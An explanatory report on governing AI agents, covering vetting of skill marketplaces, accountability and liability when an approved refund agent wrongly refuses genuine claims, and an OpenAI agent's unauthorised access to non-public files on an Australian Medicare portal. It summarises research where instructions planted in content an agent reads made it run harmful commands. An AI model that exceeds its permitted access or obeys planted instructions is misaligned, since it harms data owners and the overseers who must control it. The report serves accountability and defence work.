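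Disagreement between scanners would be a problem for a strict store too. Suppose the retailer considers 200 skills that resemble those on ClawHub in May. Reviewing every skill that at least one of the three scanners flagged would mean checking about 106. Reviewing only those that all three flagged would mean checking one or two and missing most of the problems. Rejecting every skill with powerful abilities wouldn't work either, because Xiong and Zhang found signs of such abilities in 85 percent of the skills they could read, including signs of running commands on the user's computer in 58 percent.

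Unlike ClawHub, the retailer can review every skill on the longer list. At an hour each (an invented figure), 106 reviews would take one person about three weeks. The retailer should also check a few of the unflagged skills, since Xiong and Zhang's annotators found a problem in about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. It would do this as part of its own approval step, whatever checks the store had already run.

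The retailer should also keep its own copy of each skill it approves. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly list skills stored on GitHub, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose GitHub addresses a stranger could have taken over after the owner abandoned them. After a takeover, anyone who installed one of those skills could have received something different from what the marketplace had scanned.

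Reviewing skills also has a limit, because a skill is only one part of an agent. Li and colleagues gave an agent 200 flagged skills and planted harmful instructions in the outside content it read, as a dishonest customer might in an email to the refund agent. The agent carried out the planted instructions with 97 of the skills. In 95 of those cases the weakness was in how the agent itself ran commands, and 56 of the 97 skills had already passed the human review.

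They then repeated the 97 cases with an agent that could start a program but couldn't pass text to the computer's command line. The harmful command succeeded in 10 cases, compared with 92 when they reran the original setup. They used a small, older OpenAI model, so a newer agent might resist more of these attacks. No skill had changed between the two runs, so a store that vetted only skills would have missed most of the danger. To find it, the retailer would have to test the refund agent with its skills installed, using messages like those dishonest customers send.

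## Who answers when an approved agent causes harm?

A retailer can run every test suggested so far and still find that its refund agent has treated customers badly. The customers can usually turn to the retailer, because it owes them the money. It is less clear who answers to the retailer for the faulty agent, and who inside the retailer answers for approving it.

### What it means to answer for something

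In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a supplier that publishes a report on its agent's mistakes is being open, but it has not been held to account if no one can question the report or act on it.

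An agent governance board is well placed to hold an agent's owner to account, because the owner has to explain what the agent does, and the members can ask questions and withdraw the agent if they don't like the answers. Once an approved agent causes harm, though, the board also has to explain its own conduct, and the proposals for such boards say little about who would question it. The firm's directors could, since they can have the members replaced, but customers can't, because they probably don't know the board exists and have no general right to see its minutes.

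A marketplace has the same weakness. Its operator can question a supplier, reject its agent and remove it later, but the retailer has no similar power over the operator. The operator may not have to explain to the retailer why it admitted a faulty agent, and the retailer's main sanction is to use another marketplace.

### A refund agent that refuses too often

Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent from a small supplier through an external store. The store admits the agent, and the retailer's board approves it after a trial on 500 old claims. The agent decides claims by itself, and a clerk reviews any refusal that a customer disputes.

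In March the supplier moves the agent to a newer language model and rewrites its instructions to catch more fraud. From then on, the agent treats the words "left in a safe place" in a courier's record as proof that the customer got the parcel. Over ten weeks it decides 19,000 claims and refuses 5,000, of which 3,000 are genuine and worth $40 each on average. (All these numbers are invented.) The spending cap never triggers, because the agent is paying out too little.

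| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | Who could make it answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That it had released a new model, but not that anyone used it for refunds | Kept the old model available for longer | The supplier, under its contract |
| Supplier | That it had changed the model and the instructions | Tested the new version on refusals, or warned its customers | The retailer, under its contract, and the store |
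| Store | That an earlier version had passed its review | Required notice of such changes | Buyers, as far as the store's terms allow |
| Agent governance board | The trial results and the limits it had set | Ordered repeated tests and an audit of refusals | Senior management and the directors |
| Owner (head of customer service) | That refunds had fallen and complaints had risen | Switched the agent off | Their manager and the board |
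| Directors | Whatever management reported | Asked for figures on wrongful refusals | Shareholders, but rarely with success |

Only the supplier knew about the change in advance, and the owner was the first who could see its effects. Rerunning the 500 old claims every week, as suggested earlier, would have turned up about 80 mistakes instead of five, if the old claims mentioned safe places as often as the new ones. If the owner had then stopped the agent after a week, it would have wrongly refused about 300 customers instead of 3,000.

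### How responsibility gets lost

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns while in use may act in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concludes that blaming them would then be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

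This only partly fits the refund agent. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would misread "left in a safe place", but the supplier knew that new instructions can change an agent's decisions and could have tested for that. People can be responsible for taking a risk, as the owner of a dangerous dog is, even if they didn't foresee the exact accident. The argument for the gap is stronger when no reasonable test would have found the mistake. Even then, the law can make somebody pay without finding that they did anything wrong.

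The second way is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejects both automatically blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole group equally, since both ignore what each person did. He would look at each person's contribution and ask whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. By that standard the supplier has the most to explain, followed by the owner, who had the complaint figures. The model developer probably has the least.

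The third way puts the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that blame tends to fall on the human operators of automated systems, even when they had little control. Like a car's crumple zone, these operators absorb the damage, but they protect the system rather than the people inside it.

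At the retailer, this would happen to the clerks. A clerk with two minutes per dispute sees the agent's summary, "parcel delivered", and confirms the refusal. The log shows the clerk's name beside a decision the agent made. An investigation could easily lead to more training for clerks without anyone examining the supplier's update. To prevent this, the log should also record what the clerk could see.

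### What customers can claim

In the EU, a seller bears the risk of a lost parcel until the consumer has it. The 3,000 customers can therefore claim their refunds from the retailer, regardless of whose software refused them.

A similar excuse failed in a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline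 responsible for everything on its website and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also reveals little about suppliers, since apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it, as the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes. The decision supports the view that a firm answers to its customers for its own software, but it doesn't help the firm recover any compensation it pays from whoever built it.

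Moffatt's award came to about C$812, including interest and fees, but few people would go to a tribunal over $40. If one in ten of the refused customers pursued their claims, the retailer would pay them $12,000 and keep the $108,000 it owed to the rest. This outcome is less likely in the EU, where consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a whole group. In the United States, many firms' terms require customers to settle disputes one by one in private arbitration.

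#### Product liability

Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects from its own later updates, which would include the supplier's change in March.

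However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover customers who only lose money, so it wouldn't help anyone whose refund the agent refused. US product liability law usually has a similar limit. Someone who bought an agent to run their home would have a stronger claim if it switched off the heating in January and the pipes burst.

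Such a person might also have a claim against the store. Under the directive, an online platform that lets consumers buy from traders can be liable if two conditions hold. The platform must have presented the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. It must also have failed, within a month of being asked, to name a responsible company in the EU or whoever supplied the product. A store can therefore avoid most of this liability by keeping good records of its suppliers. A store that sells only to firms seems to fall outside the rule.

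US courts disagree about whether a marketplace counts as a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, though another company had sold it. Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result over a remote control whose battery a child had swallowed, because Amazon had never owned the product. An agent store takes payments but doesn't store or ship goods, so it's unclear how far the California reasoning would extend to it.

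#### Recovering the cost from the supplier

The retailer would still want compensation from the supplier. It can't reasonably ask for the $120,000 in refunds, since it owed customers that money anyway. Its losses are the customers who leave and the cost of correcting the mistakes. Reopening 5,000 refused claims at 20 minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or $50,000 at $30 an hour. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to three months of an $80,000 yearly fee, the supplier pays $20,000 and the retailer bears the rest. The board should therefore read the liability clause before it approves the agent.

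In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims directly against the maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The ruling only let the case continue, and it concerned a task that employers had handed over to the software. The refund supplier does something comparable, but wrongly refusing a refund isn't usually discrimination.

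### What regulators and shareholders can demand

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Here the supplier is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

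From those dates, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and have it assessed before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A store might count as a distributor, which must check that the provider has completed the required paperwork.

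Refunds aren't on the Act's list, so almost none of this would apply to the refund agent. But the list does include judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the agent would become high-risk if the retailer started using it to decide which customers may pay in instalments. The retailer would then take on the provider's duties because it had changed the agent's purpose. Singapore's guidance recommends a new review when a firm changes how it uses an agent, and such a review could prevent this.

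The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI. The European Commission dropped the proposal in 2025, so such claims depend on national law.

Shareholders can try to hold the directors to account. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight that dates from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and these cases rarely succeed.

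*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit go ahead because the directors apparently had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. Food safety was central to Blue Bell's business, whereas a refund desk is a side matter for a retailer. An online bank whose agents move customers' money would be much closer to Blue Bell's situation. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a senior executive in charge of customer service could face such a claim too. Any money recovered would normally go to the company, not the customers.

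### What the approval does

The board's approval can protect the firm. If somebody accuses the retailer of carelessness, the board's minutes can show that people from several departments tested the agent, limited its powers and planned for failures. In Delaware, regular reports from an agent governance board also give directors evidence that a reporting system exists. The approval wouldn't reduce what the retailer owes for lost parcels, because that debt doesn't depend on fault.

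The same minutes can count against the firm. Suppose they record that the agent wrongly refused five claims in the trial and that the board accepted this to save clerks' time. After the failure, a lawyer for the customers would cite that page as proof that the retailer knew the agent made such errors. If later minutes record the rising complaints and no action follows, the complaints start to look like the ignored warnings in *Caremark* cases. A cautious legal department might advise the board to write less down, which would make it harder to find out what went wrong.

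The approval can also help everyone avoid blame. The supplier can argue that the retailer's board tested the agent, and the board can reply that the store had validated it. The store's terms probably make the supplier responsible. Inside the firm, the owner can point to the board, and each of its seven members can say the decision was collective. Bovens describes the choices a forum has. It can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person according to their contribution. A court will usually choose the organisation, which compensates the customers but doesn't address the head of customer service's failure to read the complaint figures.

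Whether an approval clarifies responsibility or blurs it depends largely on how the board writes it. A record that reads only "The board approved the refund agent" spreads the blame. It would be better to record that the head of customer service accepts a wrongful refusal rate of up to 1 percent, that the security team will rerun the old claims each week, and that the owner must suspend the agent if the rerun finds more than 15 mistakes. This approach is close to Cuneo and colleagues' requirement that an accountable person accept the remaining risk. Such a record also protects people who did their part, since the security team can show that it ran the tests. The firm would have to give the owner time to do the monitoring, or the owner would become another of Elish's crumple zones.

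One argument against writing approvals this way is that owners who are blamed personally may ask only for agents that draft text, and the retailer would then lose useful automation. Someone should also answer for refusing a good agent, but the customers who wait longer as a result never find out about the refusal.

### The Medicare portal: who was told, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about spending under Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an unreleased model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI had set it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. No customer's board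 had approved the agent and no store had admitted it, so the case can't show how well approval works. But it is unusually well documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament.

The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the date of the report to the cyber agency, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement.

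| Date | Who found out | How |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Apparently nobody | The agent got into the portal at around 4 to 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of past training runs, which followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
| 10 September | Nobody at first | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
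| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff | A daily check of the mailbox |
| 14 September | Other technology executives at the agency | A message from its head of information security |
| 15 September | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | A report from Services Australia |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials | Word from within the government |
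| 24 September | The public | An announcement by the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese |

KBIA dates the access to 18 July, but OpenAI and the other accounts put it in June. The announcement came 97 days after the access. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI hadn't noticed the access, for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told Australia, and for the last 14 the news was being passed through the government.

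It is unclear when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or its directors first knew of the incident. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The security team had recorded the incident about three weeks before that meeting. Either the news hadn't reached Altman or he didn't formally raise it, and these would be quite different failures.

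OpenAI put the delay down to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and accepted that it was better to tell those affected early, even with partial information. He said OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

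The first notice was unreliable despite the extra weeks of investigation. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. By late September, according to IT-Online's account of the company's statement, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Australian officials weren't confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA.

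Australia got the explanation and the chance to ask questions that Bovens's definition requires, though Altman declined to appear at the inquiry, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The consequences have been slight. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and Head Topics reports that OpenAI will probably escape penalties.

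Instead, the Australian government is writing rules for future cases. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose full text it hasn't published, and it plans a regulator that can fine AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to stop harm their AI models caused. Under such a law, a detailed approval record would be valuable evidence that a company took reasonable steps. Companies that report on time would probably get some protection from penalties, which would weaken their incentive to keep fewer records.

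Given the mailbox example, the retailer's contract should name a contact at each company and set a deadline for a first notice, even if the facts are incomplete. Forty-eight hours seems feasible, since Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later breach within that time. The retailer should also decide in advance who will tell its customers, because the 3,000 people whose claims it refused won't see the supplier's incident reports.

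### Putting a name on every agent

Australia learned whose agent had been on its server because OpenAI admitted it. Several researchers want agents to carry that information themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up facts about that copy, such as past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which would link an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. A website could then require this link before letting an agent do anything important, much as a bank checks who is opening an account.

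Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, approach the question from economics. Markets rely on people being able to find the other party and take them to court, which is one reason governments register companies. Registering agents and tying them to people or companies would make this possible for deals that agents make. Hadfield and Koh also discuss giving agents their own legal status, so that they could hold money and be sued. That would be risky for customers unless the law required agents to hold enough money. Without that requirement, the retailer could put $1,000 in the refund agent's account and send all 3,000 customers there, and the argument the tribunal rejected from Air Canada would become valid.

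Tying agents to identified companies is the safer of the two ideas, but it leaves several questions open:

- **Which company the ID should name.** The refund agent involves a model developer, a supplier and a retailer. Customers need the retailer's name, while an investigator would also want the supplier's and the version of the model.
- **Whether the company can pay.** A supplier could register its agents under a subsidiary with no assets. A requirement to carry insurance might help, but insurers have little data on how often agents fail.
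- **What happens to agents without a company behind them.** Anyone can run OpenClaw at home, and nobody is in a position to make them register it.
- **Who may look up the ID.** A public lookup could reveal which person sent an agent to a medical or political website. Restricting it to courts and police would protect privacy but leave ordinary victims dependent on them.

An agent ID would have saved some time in the Medicare case only if Services Australia had looked for it. Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia could have blocked every agent without an ID, but the portal was open to the public, so the agency would first have needed a way to tell agents from people.
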